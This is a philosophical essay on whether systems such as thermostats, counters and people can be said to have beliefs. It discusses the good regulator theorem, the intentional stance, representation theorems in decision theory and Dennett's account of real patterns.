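The earlier, probabilistic version of the theory has a similar feature. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) consider machines that receive inputs but take no actions, and interpret their states as probability distributions over a hidden variable. Every machine has a trivial interpretation of this kind, but not every machine has a non-trivial one. If a machine has finitely many states and any input might take it from any state to any other, then a consistent interpretation must assign the same beliefs to every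 state. So whether a machine has a non-trivial interpretation is a fact about the machine, which an experimenter could in principle test by measuring how its states change.

### One counter, two reasoners

A machine that admits interesting interpretations can admit several that conflict. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor describe a counter that receives a stream of heads and tails and keeps a running total of each, starting both at 1. After 7 heads and 3 tails, it is in state (8, 4).

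On one interpretation, the counter is estimating the bias of a coin, that is, its probability p of landing heads. State (i, j) stands for a distribution over p whose density is proportional to

pⁱ⁻¹(1 − p)ʲ⁻¹.

In the initial state, (1, 1), this distribution is uniform over the possible values of the bias. In state (i, j), its mean is i/(i + j). After 7 heads and 3 tails, the state is (8, 4) and the mean is 8/12, or about 0.667.

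On another interpretation, the counter already knows that the coin has one of two biases and is trying to work out which. Suppose the two are 0.6 and 0.4, and that they are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 7 heads and 3 tails the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5.06 to 1, so the probability that the bias is 0.6 is about 0.835. (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor use biases of 0.75 and 0.25, for which the figure would be 0.988.)

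Both interpretations obey Bayes' theorem exactly, whatever sequence of heads and tails arrives, but their conclusions differ. A reasoner estimating the bias would give the next flip a 0.667 chance of landing heads, while one choosing between 0.6 and 0.4 would give it only 0.567. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the estimator would put the bias close to 0.7. The other reasoner would be almost certain that it was 0.6, because it never considered 0.7 possible.

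Many more than two interpretations are also possible. An observer can credit the counter with any initial opinion about the bias, as long as the observer also takes it to treat the flips as independent, because the two totals are then all it needs to know about the flips. If the observer takes the counter to consider only biases of 0.3 and 0.4 possible, then on that interpretation it will keep expecting tails however many heads it counts.

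The five belief maps in the table differ less than the counter's interpretations do. The first map is the most precise, and the other four are vaguer versions of it. The counter's interpretations can't all be versions of one opinion, because some rule out what is likely under others. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor conclude that nobody could determine the "correct" interpretation from the machine's dynamics alone. The counter also doesn't act on its totals, so unless someone connects it to a device that does, it has no behaviour that might support one interpretation over another.

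### The argument for conventionalism

Beliefs, sentences and maps can all be about something, a property philosophers call "intentionality". John Searle distinguishes three cases. A woman who believes that it is raining has intrinsic intentionality, because her belief is about the rain however anyone else interprets her. The sentence "it is raining" has derived intentionality, because it is about the rain only through speakers' use of it. If she complains that her car doesn't want to start in wet weather, she is describing the car as if it had desires. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, which is a figure of speech and not a kind of intentionality.

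The controller's beliefs can't be intrinsic in this sense if they depend on an observer's choices, but they might be derived. If an engineer built the counter to estimate the bias of coins and labelled its display to show this, then state (8, 4) would mean "about 0.667" in much the same way that a word means something. Virgo and colleagues allow for this, noting that a question about the correct interpretation may be a question about something external to the system, such as its designer's intention. When there is no designer, as with a lizard, the attributed beliefs seem to be as-if beliefs. Virgo and colleagues describe their work as building on research into "as-if" agency.

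A conventionalist can build the following argument on this material.

1. To attribute beliefs to a system is to choose a map from its states to beliefs, along with the boundary, the goal and the attributed model that the map requires.
2. Whenever one such choice fits a system, other choices fit it too, and some of them attribute incompatible beliefs.
3. The system's dynamics do not favour any one of the fitting choices over the others.
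4. Apart from the dynamics, only the purposes of the people doing the interpreting could favour one.
5. Therefore no fact about the system makes one fitting attribution correct and its rivals wrong.

This argument is hard to dismiss because its conclusion is narrow. Someone who accepts it can agree that most attributions fail, since most maps are inconsistent. They can also agree that a fitting attribution can be useful, and that within a community of engineers there may be a right way to read the dial. They deny only that the system itself determines which attribution is correct.

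The examples give good support to the claim that rival attributions fit (2). They also support the claim about dynamics (3), provided that "fit" has the same meaning as in the theorem. They don't give the same support to the claim that nothing else could favour one attribution (4), because that claim covers everything the theorem leaves out.

### Whether a choice of frame is arbitrary

Conventionalists can find support in a related debate about agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to obtain reward. It takes agency to be the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. It adopts an existing account on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to serve that goal. The paper argues that deciding whether a system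 meets any of these four conditions requires a prior commitment, one for each condition, and it calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

For the boundary, Abel and colleagues repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Judging the source of an action requires choosing the variables in a causal model. A bird seems to be the source of its own flapping, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its own fall. But they cite work showing that in some cases a causal model shows an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another.

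It is too easy for an observer to attribute goals to things. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. Adaptation raises a similar problem. The heating controller adapts in the sense that its action changes with the temperature, but its response to a given reading never changes, so in another sense it doesn't adapt.

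Abel and colleagues describe these commitments as arbitrary, but their examples support only the weaker claim that a verdict about agency requires choosing a frame. The choice would be arbitrary only if no frame were better than another, and Abel and colleagues suggest one way of ranking frames, by how useful each is for prediction or explanation. In the example of the stick, a person and a person-plus-stick are two different systems, each of which can have its own properties, so the example doesn't present rival answers to one question. Abel and colleagues grant that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other conditions, and they say that their argument is philosophical and that a formal proof remains to be found.

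In a two-sentence footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency depended on a frame of reference, it would be a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of the system. As it stands, the objection would also imply that a train's speed is not objective, since speed depends on a frame of reference too.

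Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at how a system processes information. They distinguish systems that respond without memory, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. They propose that only the last kind can be agents. This is supposed to depend on the system alone, but their examples suggest that the description still matters. They list the classical on/off thermostat among the systems without memory and the "bang-bang" thermostat among those with it, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for control that is either fully on or fully off. Perhaps they had in mind a thermostat that lets the room cool a little before it switches back on, which has to keep track of whether the heating was last on or off.

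Abel and colleagues therefore make a good case for the mildest kind of observer-relativity. A conventionalist would also have to show that there is no answer even after someone chooses a frame, or that there is no reason to choose one frame over another.

### From "several interpretations fit" to "there is no fact"

Suppose a spy enciphers a twelve-letter message with a random key of the same length. For any twelve-letter text, some key would decipher the ciphertext into it. The ciphertext alone therefore fits "attack at dawn" and "come home soon" equally well. Yet the spy sent only one message, and the ciphertext encodes that one because of the key she used, which is not part of the ciphertext.

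The 2021 version of the consistency condition depends only on the machine's states and how inputs change them, not on the machine's real surroundings. The later theorem brings in the environment through the regulating set, but neither version depends on how the system came to exist, what its parts do, or which interpretations would help anyone predict it. In a footnote, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor leave open the possibility that some broader context could distinguish between rival interpretations, for example if a designer intended one of them or evolution selected for it. So there may still be grounds for preferring one interpretation even if the dynamics favour none.

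*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), a preprint that applies the theorem to a more abstract kind of observer, says that the "model" in the theorem is an external observer's interpretation and "not an intrinsic representation". The theorem supports the first half of this claim but not the second, since it leaves open whether some regulators have beliefs in a stronger sense. The detective is a good regulator too, and the theorem doesn't show that her suspicions about the cook exist only in the mind of whoever is studying her.

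A conventionalist may answer that the spy had a key, but a heating controller has nothing like one. That could well be true of the controller. But the argument succeeds only if the same is true of every system, including people, and the only way to establish that is to examine each thing that might serve as a key.

Rival interpretations also share some beliefs. In all five belief maps in the table, the controller in h has ruled out 2 and 3, and the controller in c has ruled out 3. These claims don't depend on which regulating set the observer chooses. The shared beliefs are exactly the ones that the largest regulating set provides, since it is the union of all the others. An observer who uses the largest set therefore attributes nothing that a rival set would contradict, which is a better reason to prefer it than its size.

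Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might similarly try to eliminate the observer by studying every way of dividing a system into agent and environment, every possible goal and every valid way of achieving it. For the controller, letting the good set vary makes all 25 belief maps possible. One of these is total uncertainty, so no temperature is ruled out by all of them. The controller's interpretations share definite beliefs only after someone has specified what counts as success.

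### The regress

Conventionalism has a further problem when it is applied to everyone. A convention needs people to keep it, and they keep it partly because they expect others to do so. An expectation is a kind of belief. The observer of the heating controller herself believes that the controller has two states, that the room has four temperatures, and that it would be convenient to interpret h as "exactly 1". If the controller's beliefs are conventions because they depend on her choice, conventionalists still have to explain what her own beliefs are.

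The observer's own beliefs might be conventions too, which hold because a second observer interprets her. But then the second observer's beliefs need a third observer, and so on. There is no infinite series of observers, and if there were, none of them would have beliefs until the next one did. A circle of observers, such as two people who interpret each other, doesn't help, because each would need to have beliefs before the other could. Nor can the first observer give herself beliefs by interpreting herself, since she would already have to believe something to do it. So either somebody has beliefs that are not conventions, or having beliefs does not require an observer.

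A conventionalist could try to describe observers without using the notion of belief. On this view, an observer is a physical system that produces sentences such as "the controller thinks it is cold", and a convention is just a regularity in which sentences such systems produce. This avoids the regress, but it undermines the argument for conventionalism, which relied on the observer's purposes to explain why we prefer one fitting interpretation to another. A purpose needs an interpretation as much as a belief does. The conventionalist would then no longer be claiming that beliefs are conventions, and would be close to claiming that there are no beliefs.

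Searle avoids the regress by accepting that some beliefs are not conventions. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on speech acts and intentionality, he holds that language derives its intentionality from the more basic, biological intentionality of the mind and brain. The chain of interpreters therefore stops at the first one, who already has beliefs of her own. Preston explains that Searle regards computation as relative to an observer, but the content of a mental state as independent of one. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* takes as a premise that minds have "an intrinsic mental content."

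This stops the regress but doesn't solve the original problem. A brain also keeps things within bounds, so the theorem supplies belief maps, presumably a great many, for people as well as for heating controllers. Searle needs some feature of the brain to make one of these maps correct. Calling the content "intrinsic" implies that such a feature exists but doesn't identify it.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the word "intrinsic". Van Moer complains that philosophers have no strict definition of intrinsic intentionality and often confuse it with original intentionality. Original intentionality is usually the kind that isn't derived from the intentionality of anything else. It need not depend only on what is inside the thing that has it. A belief could get its content from the believer's past, for instance, without an observer supplying it. Van Moer also argues that a thing's intentionality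 can be partly intrinsic and partly observer-relative. That would fit the heating controller quite well, since the observer supplies the good set and the machinery determines which beliefs go with it.

Daniel Dennett denies that anyone, humans included, has original intentionality. Nanay (2006) quotes his claim that ours is "highly derived", in just the same way as that of our robots, maps and books. Ours comes from natural selection, or "Mother Nature". To make this plausible, Dennett imagines someone who builds a robot to carry her in hibernation to the twenty-fifth century. She will be unconscious for four hundred years, so the robot must find its own energy, avoid danger and make plans she could not have foreseen. Its goals still derive from hers, however independent it becomes. Dennett thinks we are related to natural selection much as the robot is related to her.

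But natural selection, unlike the sleeper, has no beliefs. If it can still give our states their content, the regress ends in a process that adopts no conventions. What we believe would then depend on our history instead of on anyone's choice, and conventionalism would be false of us. If selection can't do this without an interpreter, the regress starts again. Ruth Millikan, who shares Dennett's respect for natural selection, thinks his view requires an interpreter. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she observes that for Dennett the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance, which explains a thing by what it is designed to do. On this view, we understand nature's designs by treating nature as if it had purposes, so we always have some freedom in how we read them. Dennett accepts this freedom because he doesn't believe there is a deeper fact that an interpretation could get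 wrong.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies to Dennett more directly. It identifies four claims that he seems to want to defend, and argues that he fails to establish any of them for the contents of thoughts. Two of the claims are that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. It is hard to see how both could be true, since "derived" loses its point if nothing contrasts with it.

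The other way to end the regress is to do without the observer. An interpretation map is a mathematical function, and the five functions in the table would fit the heating controller even if nobody had ever thought of them. If a system has beliefs whenever a suitable map exists, nobody has to adopt the map, so the system's beliefs don't depend on an observer's beliefs. They would not be conventions, because nobody would have agreed on anything. But there would still be too many of them, since the controller has 25 maps about its room before anyone specifies a good set. Without an observer, something else has to specify that set, and the obvious candidate is the controller's behavior.

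## Whether behaviour can fix beliefs when goals are also unknown

The same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. Wherever the heating controller starts, the temperature ends up alternating between 1 and 2, so an observer might infer that the controller's goal is to keep it there. This inference assumes that the controller is right about what its signals do. Everything it does also fits another explanation, in which it believes its wires are crossed, so that the "heat" signal cools the room and the "cool" signal warms it. On this explanation, its goal is to keep the room as uncomfortable as possible, and it sends "heat" after a low reading to make a cold room colder. It keeps failing, but it attributes the failures to random draughts.

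The same problem arises with people. A man who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sun and want shade. If we knew what he wanted, we could infer what he expected, and vice versa, but we can infer neither from the umbrella alone. Seeing that he takes it only on grey mornings would help only if we assumed that he connects grey skies with rain.

### Attribution as optimality

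In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute beliefs and goals to a system jointly. They ignore its internal states and consider only its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of past actions and sensor readings. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to readings it will never receive, so any remaining uncertainty about the system's beliefs is not due to a lack of behavioural data.

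The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, this environment also produces an on-or-off success signal. McGregor and colleagues call the combination a "teleo-environment". The observer attributes to the system the goal of making the signal come on at least once. The system cannot see the signal, so it may keep trying after it has succeeded. If no policy would be more likely to succeed than the system's own, the observer may interpret the system as believing it is in this environment and wanting whatever the signal marks. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

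An observer can always find beliefs and a goal that make a system's policy optimal. For example, the observer can attribute to the system the belief that success is impossible, which makes every policy optimal because all have the same zero chance of succeeding. A stricter condition requires the system's policy to be the *only* optimal one. Anyone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could then work out exactly what the system would do. One might expect only agents to meet this condition.

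### A belief for every machine

McGregor and colleagues prove in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that every deterministic policy meets this condition. A music box that has no sensors and repeats the same tune shows how such a proof can work. In one possible environment, each correct note has a one-in-two chance of turning on the success signal, but after a single wrong note the signal can never come on again. A box that always plays correctly is certain to succeed eventually. A box whose third note is wrong gets only two chances, so its probability of success is 3/4. However late the first wrong note comes, the box may not have succeeded yet, and if it hasn't, it never will. Playing the tune is therefore the only optimal policy, and an observer may say that the music box believes it must play exactly these notes or fail.

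The same method works for systems with sensors. The imagined environment produces every possible sequence of readings with nonzero probability, and the correct action after each sequence is defined as whatever the policy gives.

A policy that randomises can never be uniquely optimal for any combination of belief and goal. Suppose a box tosses a coin at the start to choose between two tunes. Its chance of success is the average of the two tunes' chances. That average can be the highest possible only if the two chances are equal, in which case always playing the first tune would be optimal too. So the policies that are uniquely optimal for some combination of belief and goal are exactly the deterministic ones.

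McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", a physicists' term for a result that rules out an approach, in this case identifying agents by their behaviour. If only agents acted optimally for some goal, an experimenter could test whether a system was an agent by watching what it did. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed a statistical test along these lines, which assumes that the experimenter already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. The theorem makes that assumption hard to justify on behavioural grounds, because any deterministic device is also optimal for some goal.

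No one has to take the music box's beliefs seriously, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that this kind of attribution would rarely, if ever, be a fruitful way to explain a real agent. An obvious complaint is that it explains nothing, because to describe the imagined environment we have to list the notes that count as correct, and we get that list from the tune. But the framework doesn't rule out such attributions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that it determines only which attributions are permissible, not which are better.

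They suspect that the remedy may lie in the limits on what an agent can remember or compute. In a well-known puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical motorway exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home one time in four. A driver with a memory would pass the first exit and take the second. So a random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies without memory, although no random policy is uniquely optimal among all policies. An observer who knew what the driver could remember would therefore interpret his behaviour differently. But this requires the observer to know something about the driver besides his policy.

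### How the attributed goal changes the belief

McGregor and colleagues also ask how the beliefs attributed to an agent should change as it acts and receives readings. The answer is close to Bayes' theorem applied to the readings, but the agent's goal can affect the update too.

In one example, an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it into environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise the step fails and the agent enters environment Y, where only action B would bring success. The agent cannot distinguish X from Y with its sensors.

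For example, a castaway in fog wants the crew of a passing ship to see her at least once. She fires a flare, which the crew has a 0.9 chance of seeing. If they see it, they turn west to look for a landing place (X). If they don't, they sail on to the east (Y). She has one flare left and can fire it in either direction. A flare to the west could reach only a crew that had already seen her, so her overall chance of being seen would stay at 0.9. A flare to the east would raise that chance to 1, so she should fire east even though the ship is nine times as likely to be in the west.

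An observer can describe her beliefs at this point in two ways. In the first, she updates on what she has observed and on the assumption that she has not yet succeeded. If nobody has seen her, the ship must be in the east, so the observer describes her as certain that it is there. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". They prove that if a policy is optimal for some imagined environment, the rest of the policy after any possible series of actions and readings is optimal for that environment updated in this way.

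In the second description, she updates only on what she has observed, and she is 90% confident that the ship is in the west. To make it optimal for her to fire east, the observer has to adjust her goal so that only the first sighting counts as a success. If the ship is in the west, she has nothing left to gain, so she acts as she would if it were in the east. This adjustment doesn't change any policy's chance of at least one success, so every policy that was optimal before is still optimal.

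For a human castaway, the second description is clearly better. She would think that the ship was probably in the west, and that if so, her second flare wouldn't matter. But nothing in her policy favours this description. We could ask her where she thinks the ship is, but her answer would be more behaviour, and it would be good evidence of her beliefs only if she wanted to tell the truth. Other descriptions are also available, because the updated beliefs are just one of many permissible attributions at each step.

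The problem is easier if the observer already knows something about the agent's environment or goals. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, usually taking the environment as known. An observer who knows enough about an agent's goals can sometimes recover its model of the environment. But McGregor and colleagues note that even when the environment is known, the behaviour typically fits more than one goal.

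### From preferences to degrees of belief

Decision theorists have been trying to separate beliefs from desires since Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" in the 1920s. In *Ramsey's representation theorem*, Bradley (2004) interprets Ramsey's result as a way to measure partial belief, or belief that comes in degrees. The basic idea is to look at which bets a person would choose. If she would rather have a prize depend on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, she presumably thinks rain is more likely than not.

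The best-known result of this kind is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. Savage considers a set of possible states of the world, such as "rain" and "dry", and a set of consequences, such as getting wet. An act is a function from states to consequences. The theorem concerns a person's preferences among acts, and it requires those preferences to be coherent. For example, they must be transitive, so if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she must prefer tea to water. Given this and several more technical conditions, there is exactly one probability function p that, together with a utility function u, ranks every pair of acts as she does when each act f gets the value

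EU(f) = Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. This is the act's expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as they are for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

This appears to resolve the umbrella case, because it recovers both belief and desire from preferences, but u depends only on the consequence and not on the state in which it occurs. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains tomorrow and winning £10 if it stays dry. If £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, she must think the two equally likely. But perhaps she would need a taxi in the rain, so £10 would be worth twice as much to her then. In that case, her indifference shows that she gives rain a probability of only 1/3, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

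*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper by Edward Elliott, shows that one can replace p with any other probability function that gives a positive probability to every state that has one under p. If the utilities in each state s are multiplied by p(s) divided by the new probability of s, every preference stays the same. So the woman's bets on the weather are compatible with any probability of rain between 0 and 1, as long as the observer adjusts how much the winnings are worth to her. Savage's uniqueness result holds because his framework excludes these adjustments. But a particular person's utilities may in fact depend on the state, and her preferences among Savage's acts don't show whether they do.

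### Zynda's alternative believer

We can also fit the same preferences by keeping the utilities fixed and changing the rule for combining them with beliefs. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), points out that unless we simply assume that people maximise expected utility, preferences that fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability.

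His alternative belief function is b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. If a walker gives rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather 0.7, her alternative degrees of belief are 3.7 and 7.3. These add up to 11, but her degree of belief that it will either rain or stay dry is 10, so they are not additive, unlike probabilities.

Suppose that taking an umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. For each option, the alternative decision rule multiplies each utility by the degree of belief in the corresponding weather, subtracts that utility from the product, and adds up the results.

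| Option | Expected utility with p | Value with b under the alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6 | (3.7 × 8 − 8) + (7.3 × 6 − 6) = 59.4 |
| Leave umbrella | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63.0 |

Leaving the umbrella at home has the higher value on both calculations. The alternative values are always exactly nine times the ordinary ones, so the two methods always rank acts the same way. The change of rule is necessary, because if she put 3.7 and 7.3 into the ordinary formula, she would get 73.4 for taking the umbrella and 73 for leaving it, and would take it.

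An observer therefore has to work out simultaneously what the walker believes, what she wants, and how she turns beliefs and wants into choices. Allowing for mistakes in that last step makes the problem harder, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that preferring simple explanations is not enough to solve it.

One might reply that the two belief functions differ only in scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Zynda takes a strong version of this view. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) reports that, for him, the only real features of someone's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits her preferences. That leaves comparisons such as "rain is less likely than dry weather", but not how much less likely.

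Meacham and Weisberg object that an ordering of degrees of belief contains too little information. Few people would need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would need to think a bit harder about whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien. The difference in thinking time presumably has something to do with how far apart the degrees of belief are, which an ordering does not include. With only an ordering, we also could not say that one person is more confident of rain than another.

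This objection seems right, but Zynda's example doesn't require us to give up so much, because the two functions agree on the relative sizes of differences in belief as well as on the order. On the ordinary scale, the gap between dry weather and rain is 0.4 of the distance from impossible to certain. On the alternative scale it is 3.6 out of 9, which is also 0.4.

Elliott uses this sort of agreement to decide which representations are really rivals. He defends a "structural" realism, on which p and b can represent the same psychological state, as can a third function, 10ᵖ, that multiplies where probabilities add. (Sound engineers make a similar switch between intensities and decibels.) But he does not extend this to every representation that fits the preferences. A reluctance to bet on rain might come from doubting that it will rain or from disliking risk, and these are different states of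 mind even if they lead to the same bets. Similarly, if the woman who might need a taxi gives rain a probability of 1/3, she thinks dry weather is more likely, but if she gives it 1/2, she does not, and no change of scale can turn one opinion into the other.

Alan Hájek replies to Zynda more bluntly that the alternative function is not a probability function, so someone whose beliefs it described would not have probabilistic beliefs. Elliott responds that this follows only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on a belief. Beliefs are not themselves numbers, so even if one numerical description of them breaks the probability axioms, another may satisfy the axioms.

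### "Can be represented as" and "has"

Even if there were only one representation, it might not describe the agent's actual beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg point out that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences are perfectly coherent, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would wrongly assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the injury.

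We can infer the person's beliefs from the representation only with a further premise that the two match. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either a claim about human psychology, in which case the evidence is against it or missing, or a definition, in which case "beliefs" no longer means what we were asking about.

The theorem is hard to apply to actual people, because their preferences reliably violate its conditions. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the saving is the same. Experiments have also found violations of transitivity and of Savage's other axioms. Meacham and Weisberg respond to the weaker claim that people approximately maximise expected utility by arguing that rival theories, such as the later versions of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, give better approximations,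 though they acknowledge that some researchers dispute this. One could instead claim only that the probabilities would be accurate if someone's preferences were coherent, but nobody has observed such a person, and people could become coherent in many ways, some of which involve a different decision rule.

Defining "degree of belief" as whatever the theorem assigns avoids all this evidence, but it means that most people don't have degrees of belief, since their preferences don't meet the theorem's conditions. Those who do have them maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so makes no sense.

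Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek also challenge the connection between belief and preference in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but still finds some things more likely than others. Nobody could recover his degrees of belief from his preferences. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as basic instead of defining it in terms of preference. This explains why rival representations are not all equally good, since one may match the monk's or the walker's actual degrees of belief and another may not. But like Searle's appeal to intrinsic content, it doesn't explain what makes the match correct.

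Knowing that an agent is representable still tells us more about it in Savage's setting than in McGregor and colleagues'. A woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no expected utility representation, so when someone does have one, we learn that her choices are consistent in a way they might not have been. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, a machine that served her those drinks in a fixed way would be representable whether or not its choices were consistent, because the observer could imagine an environment in which exactly those choices led to success. Savage's result is more informative because he assumes that the observer already knows which acts the agent thinks lead to which consequences in which states, and that a consequence is worth the same in every state. McGregor and colleagues start with behaviour alone, and they find that very different kinds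 of attribution can fit it, with no simple rule for converting one into another.

In their framework, attributing a belief to a system means only that the system behaves consistently with that belief, not that it thinks about it. The framework therefore cannot separate two beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may never have formed the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. In this sense, attributing a "belief" to the music box is harmless, but it is no evidence that the music box has beliefs as people do.

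Behaviour alone therefore can't supply the good set that the heating controller lacked, because the goal we read into its behaviour depends on the beliefs we read into it at the same time. This doesn't show that beliefs must be more than the best interpretation of behaviour. The story about Holmes assumes that he could have Moriarty's beliefs and desires while still being disposed to choose exactly as Holmes would. Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge that someone might deny this is possible, but reply that the denial is one of the extra assumptions that need defending. Interpretivists do deny it, because they think that a person who is best interpreted as Holmes in everything he would do has Holmes's beliefs, whatever happened to his head.

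## The view that being interpretable is what having beliefs consists in

Interpretivists think that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. On their view, a woman expects rain if interpreting her that way works well, and whether it does is a matter of fact, even if there is no hidden item in her head for the interpreter to find. If they are right, the observer's role in the good regulator theorem does not by itself count against the regulator having beliefs, since all beliefs depend on how an interpreter could describe the believer.

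### A free choice with a factual result

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes two ways of thinking about whether a man has a certain belief. It may be like asking whether he has a virus, where observers can guess but the answer depends on what is inside him. Or it may be like asking whether he has style, where the answer depends on the questioner's interests. Dennett draws on both. He thinks beliefs are objective, but that we can detect them only by using a certain strategy to predict behaviour and seeing how well it works.

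In this strategy, called the intentional stance, the interpreter treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The main rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will mostly involve true ones. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, rightly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the interpreter starts with what a creature ought to want, such as food, comfort and survival.

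These rules help to separate beliefs from goals, which behaviour alone could not do. A man who takes an umbrella on a grey morning ought to know what grey skies mean and ought to want to stay dry, so we can say that he expects rain. Similarly, an interpreter who followed the rules would not say that the heating controller believes its wires are crossed and wants the room to be uncomfortable. But the rules rely on what a system *ought* to want, and for a controller the interpreter has to get that from another source, such as its designer.

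An obvious worry is that the stance works on everything. Dennett considers treating a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance gave us no new power to predict. The same objection applies to a music box that supposedly believes it must play exactly the right notes.

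This view might make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and sufficiently clever Martians might be able to predict us without attributing beliefs either, by tracking our particles. Dennett replies that the Martians would still be missing a real pattern in the world. Suppose they foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with much the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that these are all ways of placing one order, they have missed the pattern. Dennett writes that "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but he holds that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact.

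He concludes that a system believes something if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. He does not think a simple thermostat has much in the way of beliefs, but he denies that there is any "magic moment" at which a series of increasingly sophisticated thermostats would start to have them.

### How a noisy pattern can be real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) uses six small pictures to explain what it takes for a pattern to be real. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program made them by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on across each row to form five black bars, then adding random noise. In the cleanest picture, 1% of the dots are wrong. In the noisiest, half are wrong, and nobody can see any bars.

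Someone who wants to transmit one of these pictures exactly could send the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or she could describe the bars and then list the exceptions. The cleanest picture has nine exceptions. Giving the position of each takes 10 bits, so the list takes 90. If describing the bars and stating the number of exceptions takes another 50, the whole message is 140 bits long.

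Listing the exceptions one by one soon stops being worthwhile. With 10% noise there are 90 exceptions, and their positions alone take 900 bits. But the sender can do better by agreeing with the receiver on a numbered list of all the ways to choose 90 dots out of 900. She then sends only the number of the right arrangement, which takes about 418 bits.

| Noise | Exceptions | Bits, listing each exception | Bits, numbering the arrangements |
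|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 140 | 120 |
| 10% | 90 | 950 | 468 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,300 | 775 |
| 33% | 297 | 3,020 | 868 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,550 | 945 |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the full listing. By this test, the bars are real even with 33% noise, though they shorten the description by only 32 bits. With 50% noise, they don't shorten it at all. A pattern can be real even if nobody has thought of the shorter description, so an interpretivist can avoid the regress of observers.

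The same idea applies to systems whose physics we know completely. In John Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells can play chess. Someone who realises this can predict what the grid will do by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating what trillions of cells will do over hundreds of thousands of steps. Her predictions will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage it. Dennett thinks that we accept the same risk of error, in exchange for far less calculation, when we predict that a person will duck if we throw a brick at him.

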